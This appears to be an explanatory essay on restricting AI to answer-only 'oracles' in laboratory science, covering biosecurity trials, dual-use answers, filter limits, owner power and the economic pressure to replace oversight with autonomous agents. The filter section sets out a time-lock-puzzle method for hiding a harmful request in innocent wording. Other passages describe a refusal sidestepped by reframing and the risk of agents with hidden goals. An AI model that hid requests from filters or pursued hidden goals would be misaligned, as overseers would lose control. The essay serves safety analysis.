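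People's sense that they have understood an answer is a poor guide to whether it needs checking. Participants in the persuasion experiments felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. It is more reliable for the chemists to write down their own ranking before they see the oracle's, so that they have to explain any change of mind.

The laboratory could also measure its reliance on the AI. A manager might mix 20 deliberately wrong recommendations into 400 real ones and count how many of the 20 the reviewers reject. If they reject 12, they probably catch about 60% of errors of that kind. The manager would have to keep a secure list of the wrong recommendations so that nobody developed them. This test would not measure how many subtler errors the reviewers miss, but a falling score would be an early sign that they had stopped checking.

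### Novices in a biology laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran their trial mainly to test whether AI helps untrained people do dangerous biology. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked on five tasks modelled on the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave 77 of them internet access and the leading AI models of the time, without the software that normally blocks dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

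Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though chance could plausibly explain the difference. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

Because so few people finished, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Combining the results of all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. People with AI also got further through almost every stage. So the results are reasonable evidence against a very large benefit to novices from mid-2025 models, but not against a modest one.

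They are much weaker evidence about later models, or about a trained biologist who needs one difficult question answered. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), Anthropic treats that model as having reached the lower of its two thresholds, for non-novel chemical and biological weapons. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

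### Correct answers that help an attacker

The same answer can often be used to protect people or to harm them. The laboratory might ask which mutations would let its bacterium survive compound 417. Doctors need the answer to watch for resistance, but it would also help someone who wanted to create a resistant strain.

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* gives an everyday example in which Claude Opus 5.5 refused to help a user plan how to make a coworker unhappy. When the user instead claimed to expect such treatment and asked what to watch for, Claude listed the strategies. Someone with bad intentions could get these strategies by asking the second question.

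The paper also proves that rewording the answer cannot always solve the problem. In a large class of games where one player's gain is the other's loss, knowing the defender's best strategy makes it much easier to calculate the attacker's. Advice that always lets the defender find her best strategy therefore also lets the attacker find his, if both can read it and the attacker can calculate at least as well as the defender. In some other games, a carefully chosen part of the truth helps only the defender, so partial answers are still worth trying.

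In cryptography, a true answer can be harmful even when it is only mathematics. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a way to effectively halve the strength of HAWK's keys. A key that should take 2¹²⁸ steps to break would take only 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion times fewer. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000, although HAWK had survived two years of expert review.

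Nobody had deployed HAWK, so publication did little harm and a lot of good. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

A similar discovery about algorithms already in use led to the opposite decision. On 5 December 2026, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first, and they did not name the algorithms or reveal their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public, and said that the newer US standards for resisting quantum computers were unaffected.

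Withholding the methods gives people time to replace the weak algorithms. They may not have long, because if two companies found weaknesses separately, a third could too, and others now know from the announcement that there is something to find. Withholding the methods also prevents most mathematicians from checking the result, though Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). An oracle's operators would similarly need a few trusted outsiders to check answers that are too dangerous to publish.

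### Why a filter cannot catch everything

An oracle open to the public has to refuse some questions. The usual approach is a filter, a program that reads each question before the model does and rejects the harmful ones. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proved that for some models no efficient filter can do this reliably.

Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which hides a message so that anyone can recover it, but only after a set amount of computation. One version requires a long series of squarings, each using the previous result, so extra computers do not speed it up.

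1. The attacker locks a harmful request inside a puzzle, which takes very little time.
2. He hides the puzzle in the wording of an innocent question. If the question has 200 places where two wordings are equally natural, his choices can carry 200 bits.
3. The model recovers the puzzle from the wording, spends the time needed to open it and answers the hidden request.
4. The filter has to run much faster than the model, so it cannot open the puzzle. It sees only an ordinary question.

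The proof assumes that such puzzles exist, that the filter is much faster than the model and has no access to its internal workings, and that innocent questions vary enough to hide a message. It also uses a model built to find hidden puzzles and follow the instructions in them. This last condition matters most in practice, because the theorem shows that such models exist but does not show that ordinary models behave this way. Ball and colleagues accept that their model is contrived, but note that flaws that seemed just as artificial later led to real attacks, including the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016.

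Checking the answers instead does not remove the problem. Another of their theorems covers filters that read both the question and the answer, including filters that use more computing time than the model. For any model, there is another that takes about as long to run and gives harmful answers that no efficient filter can distinguish from the original model's answers. The proof assumes a standard of harm that neither the model nor the filter can consult. Real cases can resemble this, since nobody can look up whether a new research strategy will do harm ten years from now.

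Ball and colleagues concluded that Scientist AI could not reliably guard a more powerful system, and questioned why anyone would use the untrusted system if Scientist AI were equally powerful. Their theorem about fast filters matters less when Scientist AI is the oracle, because the guardrail then uses the same Predictor that answers the question and has no disadvantage in computing time. Their theorem about answers could still apply, but it concerns a model built to give harmful answers that look safe, and Scientist AI's training is meant to make such a model very unlikely.

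For most oracles, a filter can stop careless or ordinary misuse but cannot guarantee safety against an expert. The laboratory can avoid much of the problem by restricting the form of the questions. If chemists can only pick a compound from the list of 1,024, each question carries 10 bits and leaves almost no room for a hidden request. This applies the low-bandwidth oracle's protection to questions instead of answers, but it rules out most of what a researcher would want to ask. For open-ended questions, the laboratory has to rely more on knowing who is asking and recording what they ask.

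### The owner's advantage

An oracle's owner might misuse it even if no outsider does. *Thinking inside the box* warned in 2012 that the first owner of a capable oracle would gain great power. Restricting the AI to answering questions does not restrict its owner, who may already have money, staff, laboratories and perhaps an army. An owner with sole access could ask which companies would fail, how to break a rival's codes or how to win an election, and then act on the answers without the oracle's help.

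The discoveries announced in December 2026 are a small example. For a time, Anthropic, OpenAI and the government they told knew of weaknesses in systems that almost everyone relies on. The companies chose to disclose that the weaknesses existed, but restricting a model to answering questions would not have forced them to.

Persuasion could give owners another kind of power. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that influence could go to whoever can afford the best systems or, even if everyone had equal access, to the developers, who decide which positions their models will argue for. Cheng and colleagues worry that when many people defer to the same few systems for advice, the companies that provide them gain influence over people's values and judgements.

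So far, AI persuasion seems to offer a useful but limited advantage in politics. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching voters, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that cheap persuasion could also help small charities and local activists compete with richer opponents. A capable scientific oracle might give its owner a much larger advantage, because rivals can't offset a secret discovery in chemistry or cryptography by running a competing advertisement.

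One remedy is to give many laboratories access to the oracle, so that none has a monopoly on its answers. But each new user adds another chance of misuse. If every laboratory has a 0.1% chance of misusing the oracle each year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is about 1% with ten laboratories and 10% with a hundred. Sharing therefore works better for questions about antibiotics than for questions about breaking codes.

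Another is to supervise whoever has access, including the owner. Anthropic's application process for Mythos 5.2 lets the company supervise its customers, but doesn't let them supervise the company. To limit the owner's power, five people from different organisations could share control of the oracle, and at least three would have to approve each sensitive question. All five would see a permanent record of the questions and answers. The company's chief executive, as one of the five, could then no longer ask in private how to ruin a competitor, unless there was another copy of the model or two of the other four agreed to help.

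The choice of supervisors matters as much as their number. A government can help fix weak cryptography, but its intelligence agencies may want to exploit the weakness first. If all five keyholders answered to that government, the arrangement would only move the power from the company to the state.

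## What research loses when the system cannot act

An oracle's users have to run every experiment themselves, which slows them down. A more serious objection to the restriction is that a system that cannot act will also give worse answers, no matter how long its users wait.

The essayist Gwern made this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern also expected agents to outcompete tool AIs commercially, but the argument about intelligence does not depend on that prediction.

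### Choosing what to learn from

Some data improves a model far more than other data. In one of Gwern's examples, a program that sorts photographs has learned from 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat. Another dog would barely help, so a program that can select photographs of cats will learn faster than one that takes whatever photographs people give it.

Gwern applied this reasoning to almost every stage of building and using an AI, and counted all of the choices involved as actions.

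| What the system chooses | Example in the laboratory | Can a sealed oracle do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Where to look in its input, and how long to compute | Spend longer on an unusual molecule | Yes |
| Which existing records to learn from | Study the few compounds that worked more often | Yes |
| The size and settings of its own network | Try several versions and keep the one that best predicts held-back results | Yes, with enough computing time |
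| Which new measurements to make | Test the dose it is least sure about | It can ask, but people have to run the test |
| What to do during an experiment | Adjust the dose as the culture responds | No |

Most of Gwern's examples are choices made inside a computer, where a sealed oracle can make the same choices as an agent. For instance, today's language models use attention to concentrate on the relevant parts of their input, whether they answer questions or control a robot. Restricting a system to answers affects only its ability to take new measurements and control a running experiment.

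Gwern also offered a "trivial proof" that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always choose to do nothing except answer, so it can match a tool when acting is no help and do better when it is.

The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless, and that it plans far enough ahead to benefit from exploration. It also compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool. With limited data and computing power, the tool could still perform better because, as Gwern conceded, learning to make these extra choices uses up both. The proof covers only performance, so it doesn't address the reason people wanted an oracle, which is that an agent that can choose to only answer questions can also choose to do more.

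### Ten tests or 1,023

Suppose compound 417 works, and the chemists want to find the lowest dose that stops the bacterium's growth. They have 1,024 evenly spaced doses to choose from. They know that the highest dose works, and that every dose above the lowest effective one does too. Each test takes a night and always gives the right result.

If researchers choose each dose after seeing the previous result, they start with dose 512. If growth stops, the threshold is 512 or lower, and otherwise it is higher. Either way, 512 of the 1,024 possibilities remain. Each further test halves that number, so only one is left after 10 tests in total.

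If the chemists have to fix all the doses in advance, they need 1,023 tests. If they left out dose 300, they couldn't tell a threshold of 300 from a threshold of 301, because every other dose gives the same result in both cases. The same is true of every dose from 1 to 1,023. Doubling the number of doses would add one test if they choose each dose as they go, and 1,024 if they fix the doses in advance. The number of tests grows with the logarithm of the precision in the first case and in direct proportion to the precision in the second.

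This is a large advantage, but the AI can get it without running the tests itself. The oracle can name dose 512, a chemist can test it and type in the result, and the oracle can name the next dose. After ten nights it has the same ten results a robot would have given it. The robot would not be much faster here, since the bacterium needs a night to grow whoever runs the test. Karnofsky similarly suggested in 2012 that a tool could recommend which data to collect.

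Chemists in a hurry can also ask for several doses at once.

| Nights | Tests per night | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| 2 | 31 | 62 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |

On the two-night plan, the first 31 tests divide the doses into 32 groups of 32, and the next 31 find the threshold within the group that contains it. Looking at the results once saves 94% of the tests. An oracle whose users report back only a few times can therefore get most of the benefit of choosing its own data.

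The dose question also makes choosing as you go look better than it usually is. Doses come in order, so one result can rule out half of them. But if compound 12 fails, the chemists learn very little about compound 800 unless the two are similar. If all 1,024 compounds were unrelated, the chemists would have to test every one to find all those that work, whatever order they chose.

In the dose example, an oracle that always names the test expected to narrow the range most, without considering later rounds, will choose the same ten tests as one that plans ahead. Its developers therefore don't need to reward it for results over many questions. In other problems, an experiment may be useless by itself but essential in combination with a later one. Developers then have to accept somewhat worse experiments, let people plan the series, or reward the system across several rounds and take on the risks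 that come with that.

### When people cannot run the tests

Having people do the testing works badly when there are a great many trials and each depends on the one before. Gwern's example is a robot arm learning to grip an object. A record of random movements would probably contain no successful grips, so the system would have nothing to learn from. It has to try its best guess, see what happens and try again.

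Suppose this takes 100,000 attempts. A robot that needs ten seconds for each would finish in about 12 days. If a person had to read each instruction, move the arm and report the result, at two minutes an attempt, the work would take 83 forty-hour weeks. In principle the laboratory would lose only time, but in practice nobody would do the work, so the knowledge would be lost too. People also cannot replace the system when it has to respond within a second, for example to keep a reaction from overheating.

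Simulation can help with some of this. AlphaGo, the Go program that Gwern cites, first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It then became superhuman by playing an enormous number of games against itself, all inside a computer. An oracle could practise in the same way wherever developers have a good enough simulator. The rules of Go are enough to simulate the game perfectly, but chemists have no comparable simulator for a bacterium.

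Tacit skill is harder to assess. An experienced technician can often see that a sample has clotted or that a pipette has drawn up air, without being able to say exactly how. If she doesn't report it, the oracle won't have that information. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a 2025 study of AI systems working with atomic-force microscopes, which found that systems good at answering questions about the field were not reliably competent in the laboratory. A system trained only to answer questions may therefore give poor practical advice.

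That doesn't show that the system itself has to do the lab work. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes an AI agent that worked out procedures on real liquid-handling equipment, using dye and water. In one case, a human operator had to find the root cause of a problem before the procedure could work. In another, the agent found several flaws by itself, and the operator only decided which were worth fixing. For now, skilled people and AI systems seem to notice different things. The headline of a *Scientific American* article by Sisson (2026), *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, suggests a similar division of labour.

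An oracle could get some of the information the technician sees if the laboratory gave it photographs, instrument files and video instead of a typed summary. These are only inputs, so they give the system no means to act.

### How much comes from prediction alone

In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023) argued that intelligence can be separated from agency. A forklift has no plans of its own, but a person driving one can lift more than a champion weightlifter. Similarly, a model that has only learned to predict text could supply intelligence to any person or AI with a goal.

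Barak's main evidence was his estimate that 99.9% of the computing power for models like GPT-3.5 went into learning to predict the next piece of text, and the rest into turning the predictor into a chatbot. He expected this to last because training a large model takes trillions of small adjustments, and developers can't make that many if the model has to act and wait for a reward each time. He thought most of an agent's intelligence would come from the predictor inside it, though he didn't deny that agents would be useful or that people would build them.

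One commenter objected that training a network to do many difficult things tends to produce both intelligence and agency, and added that a predictor is very easy to turn into an agent. Both points are compatible with Barak's claim about where the intelligence comes from, but they make it less useful to anyone who wants to keep intelligence separate from agency.

The success of reinforcement learning since 2023 has weakened Barak's argument, though more in some sciences than in others. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come less from pre-training. *From AGI to ASI* suggests that if developers run out of good data, they may be able to train on data that models generate by interacting with simulations and the real world. In mathematics, a proof checker can grade an attempt in seconds, so a model gets its reward quickly. Each laboratory test still takes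 a night, so Barak's reasoning holds up much better in laboratory science. A model that predicts which compounds kill bacteria will probably have to learn mostly from existing records for some time.

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* proposes a different alternative to a single powerful agent by using many bounded services. In a laboratory, one service might rank compounds, another suggest doses, a third read growth curves and a fourth check the statistics. People would decide what to ask each one. According to Gwern's one-line summary, Drexler accepted that agency has benefits and that reinforcement learning was spreading, but still expected narrow tools to win economically.

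Reinforcement learning is compatible with Drexler's basic idea, since developers can use it to train a service that does one bounded job. But the strongest systems have turned out to be general-purpose. In much of the recent work in mathematics and laboratory science, the same model plans, writes code, reads results and checks its own work. A laboratory can still give such a model one limited task at a time, which keeps Drexler's division of labour, but the limits then come from the scaffold around the model, which is easy to change.

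### Agent teams in mathematics

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how, in August 2026, dozens of Claude agents turned the known proof of the theorem into code that Lean could check. They finished in 11 days and used about 29,500 intermediate theorems. Mathematicians had expected the job to take years, and one of them, Kevin Buzzard, held a five-year grant to do it.

The agents succeeded only after early attempts in which they lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. A shared map of theorem statements helped by showing what each result depended on and what still needed a proof. People set occasional priorities and wrote the one-line statement of the goal, but they wrote no other mathematics.

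The timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* shows why one long answer would probably not have been enough. On the third day, an agent dropped its planned route after another agent found a mistake in it. On the fourth day, an agent noticed that a lemma estimated at "days" depended on a theorem the plan rated at months. Agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and caught several false ones this way.

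A chat model could in principle have done the same work, with a person copying each proof into Lean and pasting back the error messages. At five minutes per theorem and only one attempt each, that would have taken about 61 forty-hour weeks.

Formalizing the classification of finite simple groups was a larger project, and people were more involved. The original proof covers roughly 15,000 pages by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines of code. The agents' work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record and led to a new result in group theory. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that one problem affected a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a major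 step in the classification, and that their proof takes another route.

Both projects mainly translated mathematics that people had already done. Buzzard said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the Fermat result, but a great deal about what formalisation can now do, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Other evidence, such as OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, concerns new results.

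These are strong examples of what agency adds, but the agents acted only inside a computer, where they wrote files, ran Lean and updated a shared plan. Operators could run all of this on sealed computers that store Lean's library and the relevant papers, and let out only the finished proof. For everyone outside, the system would then be an oracle that takes in a one-line theorem and returns a proof. Mathematics therefore loses very little if the system cannot act in the world, as long as it can act freely inside its own machine.

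Operators would still be taking a risk they would avoid with a predictor that answers once and stops. A team that works for 11 days needs to store notes and pass messages between agents, so operators can't reset it after every question. Training agents to persist with a problem for that long may also give them goals. If the agents did have hidden goals, they would have little opportunity to pursue them while working on a sealed computer to produce a machine-checked proof. They would have much more opportunity when working on a research strategy, because no automated check can establish whether the final answer is honest.

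### Experiments that AI systems ran

In the natural sciences, an agent has to act outside the computer to test its ideas. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team in Toronto gave an agent limited control of a laboratory instrument that separates and identifies chemicals. The chemists had prepared 28 small reactions, 24 of them attempts to make a dye with different ingredients and doses, and the agent chose which to put through the instrument. It could submit measurements without asking each time, but only within limits that a researcher had approved.

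To test the agent's choices, the team replayed the finished measurements to it and let it pick again. It reached the best reaction at about its seventh measurement. Picking at random would take 14.5 on average, the midpoint of 1 and 28. This shows that the agent chose well, but not that it had to act, because the result would have been the same if the model had named each reaction and a chemist had measured it.

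The run on the real instrument is better evidence about the researcher's time saved. During one stretch of 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from the researcher, the agent submitted 13 samples, about one every 39 minutes. An answer-only system would have needed someone on hand throughout. The run is weaker evidence about the agent's judgement, because the researcher had asked it to measure every reaction, so it chose only the order and the repeats.

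*Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026) tested how well agents choose experiments in biology, chemistry and materials science. The agents requested measurements in rounds, mostly from published laboratory data, and then predicted which untested designs would do best. To pass, an agent had to find enough good designs and predict well. The best combination of model and software, GPT-6 Astra in Codex, passed 72% of its trials. All ten combinations together passed 51 of 180 trials (28%).

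Strategies that ignored the results of earlier rounds almost always failed, as did predictions made without any new measurements. This supports Gwern less than it seems to, because Wen and Liu deliberately set the pass marks so that such strategies would fail. The benchmark shows that choosing data matters a lot for some scientific problems, but it cannot show how common those problems are.

The six tasks also had only three or four rounds each. In the largest, an agent chose four batches of 96 designs from a pool of 20,000. A person could have carried those four lists to a laboratory and brought back the results, losing no information and little time.

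Agents also gained more from feedback in some tasks than in others. In a task about biosensors, 70% of the designs that successful agents chose in the first round were good. Unsuccessful agents reached that level only in the last round, when it was too late. The agents differed before they had ordered any measurements, so the difference must have come from what they already knew and how well they used the starting data, much as Barak would expect. In a task about magnetic alloys, successful agents found most of their good designs in the last two rounds, after learning from the earlier rounds.

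Agents may also think of experiments that an expert's plan leaves out. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) compared agents in simulated laboratories with the route an expert would take. In successful runs, 36% of the agents' requests had no counterpart in the expert's route, and most of these were controls the agents had designed themselves. Three agents independently designed a small pilot test to tell a clotted sample from a missing reagent. The extra tests may or may not have been worth running, but an oracle could have suggested them too. A laboratory would lose them only if it made the oracle pick from a fixed list.

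A real experiment can also correct the system. In a Google project that Zhang Mengran (2026) described in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, an agent screening proteins thought it had found a better molecule, but control tests showed that the molecule did not really recognise its target. The agent changed its design rules, and the next round went better. Google calls the system a research prototype, and scientists still review its designs and supervise the robot. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), such tests are valuable because a physical measurement does not depend on how confident the AI is or how well it writes. That is equally true when a technician makes the measurement and reports it to an oracle.

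Other laboratories have automated more of the process. AutoDNA, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, coordinated more than 20 kinds of instrument through over 11,000 steps, according to NetEase Technology's *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026). Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026) describes a robot scientist that identified questions about yeast, recommended experiments, evaluated the results and updated its stored knowledge. These systems could save people a lot of work. How much research would lose by using an oracle instead depends on how often the next decision has to wait for the last result, and how quickly that decision must be made. The number of steps is a poor measure of the loss, because ordinary laboratory machines can carry out thousands of steps from a plan that a person has approved.

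Nobody seems to have published the comparison that would settle how much the ability to act adds to research. A laboratory could give the same model the same number of tests under three conditions: the model chooses all the tests in advance, chooses them in rounds while people run them, or controls the robots directly. Any gain from choosing in rounds would measure the value of feedback, which an oracle can also receive. Only a further gain from controlling the robots would be evidence against restricting the system to answering questions.

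## Holding to the restriction under competition

A laboratory that is satisfied with its oracle may still turn it into an agent if a rival with an agent keeps getting results first. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* predicts that people will prefer agents for economic reasons alone, unless the agents are considerably worse. The prediction depends mostly on how much human involvement slows the work.

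### The slowest step

Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering, gives the most that speeding up one part of a process can do for the whole. If a part takes up a fraction p of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Even if s is infinite, the result is only 1/(1 − p).

Suppose an antibiotic takes 100 weeks to develop. Analysis that an oracle could do takes 20 of those weeks, and people spend the other 80 ordering compounds, running tests and waiting for results. An oracle that answered instantly would cut the project to 80 weeks, making it only 1.25 times as fast. An agent that could also do 40 of those 80 weeks' work ten times as fast would cut the project to 44 weeks, making it about 2.3 times as fast as it was originally. The agent couldn't shorten the remaining 40 weeks, which include the time the bacterium needs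 to grow.

The pressure to remove people grows as the AI improves. Suppose a reviewer needs ten days to check each plan.

| Time the AI needs | Time with the reviewer | Gain in speed from removing the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 100 days | 1.1 times |
| 10 days | 20 days | 2 times |
| 1 day | 11 days | 11 times |

As an oracle improves, it becomes more tempting to let it act without waiting for a human. Gwern gives the example of a stock-trading program whose human overseer accounts for half of the delay. While the overseer remains, better software can at most double the speed of the whole process.

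The reviewer may also become less useful. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. Gwern recounts that grandmasters at first chose most of the moves, but by about 2007 the winner was increasingly the side whose human made fewer mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Research strategies are harder to judge than chess positions, so people may stay useful for longer in science. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of AI erodes the mental abilities that people need to oversee it. It concludes that developers should give the needs of human overseers as much weight as the abilities of agents. A company in a hurry might instead conclude that a reviewer who no longer catches much is not worth waiting for.

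Other writers expect the same pressure. *From AGI to ASI*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, suggests that pressure to reduce human oversight will drive AI towards autonomy. It adds that any tasks that still need people would become economic bottlenecks, which would increase the pressure to automate them. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), oversight can be expensive and undermine the main reason for buying an agent, which is that it works by itself.

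Gwern claims more broadly that buyers never wanted answers. People use Google Maps because they want to be somewhere else, and would rather not drive at all. This fits a drug company, which wants a drug and has little use for a ranking. It fits mathematics much less well, because a mathematician who asks for a proof wants the proof. Gwern also allows that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, though the pressure to adopt them would remain.

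### A game between two laboratories

Suppose two laboratories compete in a market worth 12 points a year (all the numbers here are invented). If both use oracles or both use agents, they split the market evenly. If only one uses an agent, that laboratory gets 10 points and the other gets 2. Each agent also causes occasional accidents, with average losses of 1 point for its owner, 1 for the other laboratory and 4 for everyone else.

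If its rival has an oracle, a laboratory earns 6 with an oracle and 10 − 1 = 9 with an agent. If its rival has an agent, it earns 2 − 1 = 1 with an oracle and 6 − 1 − 1 = 4 with an agent. An agent earns 3 more either way, so both laboratories choose agents and earn 4 each. They would have earned 6 each if both had kept their oracles, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, describes a similar problem in which each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The table shows how several changes would affect the two laboratories.

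| Change | If the rival has an oracle | If the rival has an agent | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Oracle 6, agent 9 | Oracle 1, agent 4 | Agent |
| Laboratories pay for all the harm their agents do | Oracle 6, agent 4 | Oracle 2, agent 0 | Oracle |
| Laboratories pay for half of the harm to others | Oracle 6, agent 6.5 | Oracle 1.5, agent 2 | Agent |
| Using an agent brings an expected penalty of 4 | Oracle 6, agent 5 | Oracle 1, agent 0 | Oracle |
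| Both fear a disaster that would ruin them both | Oracle 6, agent 5 | Oracle −3, agent 0 | Whatever the rival has |

Full liability adds 5 points to the cost of an agent, more than the 3 points a laboratory gains by choosing one. But victims may be unable to prove what caused an accident, or the laboratory may go bankrupt before it pays. If victims recover only half of their losses, the added cost is only 2.5 points, so both laboratories still choose agents.

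Verification allows the laboratories to sign an agreement with a penalty for breaking it. Without a penalty, verification does not change the payoffs. If inspectors catch 40% of violations and the penalty is 10 points, the expected penalty is 4 and both laboratories keep their oracles. If inspectors catch only 20%, the expected penalty is 2 and both cheat.

The laboratories could also enforce an agreement themselves, if each promised to build an agent as soon as it caught the other with one. A laboratory that cheated for a year before its rival found out would earn 9 points that year and 4 in every later year. It would be ahead of an honest laboratory after two years, by 13 to 12, but behind after three, by 17 to 18. If discovery took three years, the cheat would stay ahead for seven. Deterrence therefore depends heavily on quick inspections and on how long the laboratories expect to compete.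 If both believe that whoever leads in two years wins for good, the threat of retaliation will deter neither of them.

For the last row, suppose that both laboratories expect one agent to reduce each one's score by 5 points on average, through a disaster that would hurt everyone, and a second agent to reduce it by only 1 more. Each then prefers an oracle if its rival has one, but sees little reason to hold back once its rival has built an agent. Fear of a disaster is enough to keep both to oracles only if each can be confident about what the other is doing, so inspections are useful even without penalties. Both laboratories must also be afraid, because if only one is, the other builds an agent anyway, and the frightened laboratory does better by building one too.

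Real competition involves more than two laboratories, and any of them can secretly abandon the restriction by adding a short scaffold to its model. The game also leaves out customers who cannot tell checked work from unchecked work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that pressure to grow makes it rational for each company to deploy AI without verifying what it does, while hidden costs build up across the economy. Checking one AI with another may not help much, because both can miss the same errors.

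### The market in 2026

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

This is a large rise in what agents can do, but it does not measure how many people want to use them or show that they need to be able to act in the outside world. A freelance project usually ends with a file, such as a design or an analysis, which the client can examine before using. A model that could run programs on a sealed computer might do much of this work and still count as an oracle.

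Anthropic's use of its own model is better evidence of demand for agents. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the new code that Anthropic adopted. Its share had been only a few percent until early 2025, when Anthropic brought out a programming agent called Claude Code. Infobae, citing the company's securities filing, reported that the share was over 90% in September 2026. Anthropic also estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

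A model can write code just by answering questions, so the share of code written by AI shows demand for AI, but not necessarily for agents. The share rose after the release of an agent, which suggests that Anthropic's engineers wanted more than answers. The research estimate is stronger evidence, because leading a piece of work involves deciding what to do next. But it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models and covers only one company, which sells agents.

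Spending on data centres shows demand for AI but not which kind, because the same chips can run an oracle or an agent. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that, by Bloomberg's count, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending. The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

Investors' expectations may be better evidence about agents than the buildings are. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was promoting a potential market of $30 trillion as it prepared to sell shares. A company could hardly earn revenue on that scale from answers alone, so the investors who believe the figure are probably counting on AI that does people's jobs.

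The figures show strong demand for agents in software, where they work inside computers and people can often undo the agents' mistakes. This is much weaker evidence that a microbiology laboratory would pay for an AI that controls its equipment.

### LawZero's money and direction

LawZero, which is developing Scientist AI, has tried to avoid this pressure by not selling anything. It began in June 2025 with US$30 million and had raised more than US$35 million after a grant from the Gates Foundation, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. When it announced the grant that August, LawZero (2025) listed drug discovery among the expected uses of Scientist AI. In July 2026, LawZero received donated computing power from the chipmaker Nvidia.

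Much more money followed on 16 September 2026, when LawZero (2026) announced a commitment of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. Riehl (2026) reported in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that it will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing in Canada. The sum is large for safety research but small by the industry's standards. Amazon alone planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, roughly a thousand times as much.

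LawZero became a nonprofit to protect itself from both market and government pressure. Public money removes much of the market pressure but could increase the government pressure. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, welcomed the investment as a way to strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capacity". In February, Canada and Germany had signed a declaration on developing secure and sovereign AI (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND (2026), is also running a €125 million challenge to create laboratories that can compete with the United States and China. Neither government has promised to prefer an oracle if agents turn out to be more useful.

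LawZero itself is not committed to restricting its AI to answering questions. In July it described agentic extensions as "precisely the directions of current research", although the safety argument for the Predictor does not cover agents built on top of it.

Bengio's main reason for going beyond an oracle is that other companies may build agents whatever he does, and an oracle used only in its own laboratory would not protect anyone from them. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI partly as a guardrail for agents that people might create despite the risks. It would check another system's planned actions much as it checks its own answers, and block those that were too risky. LawZero expects the Predictor to be suited to this job because of its honesty.

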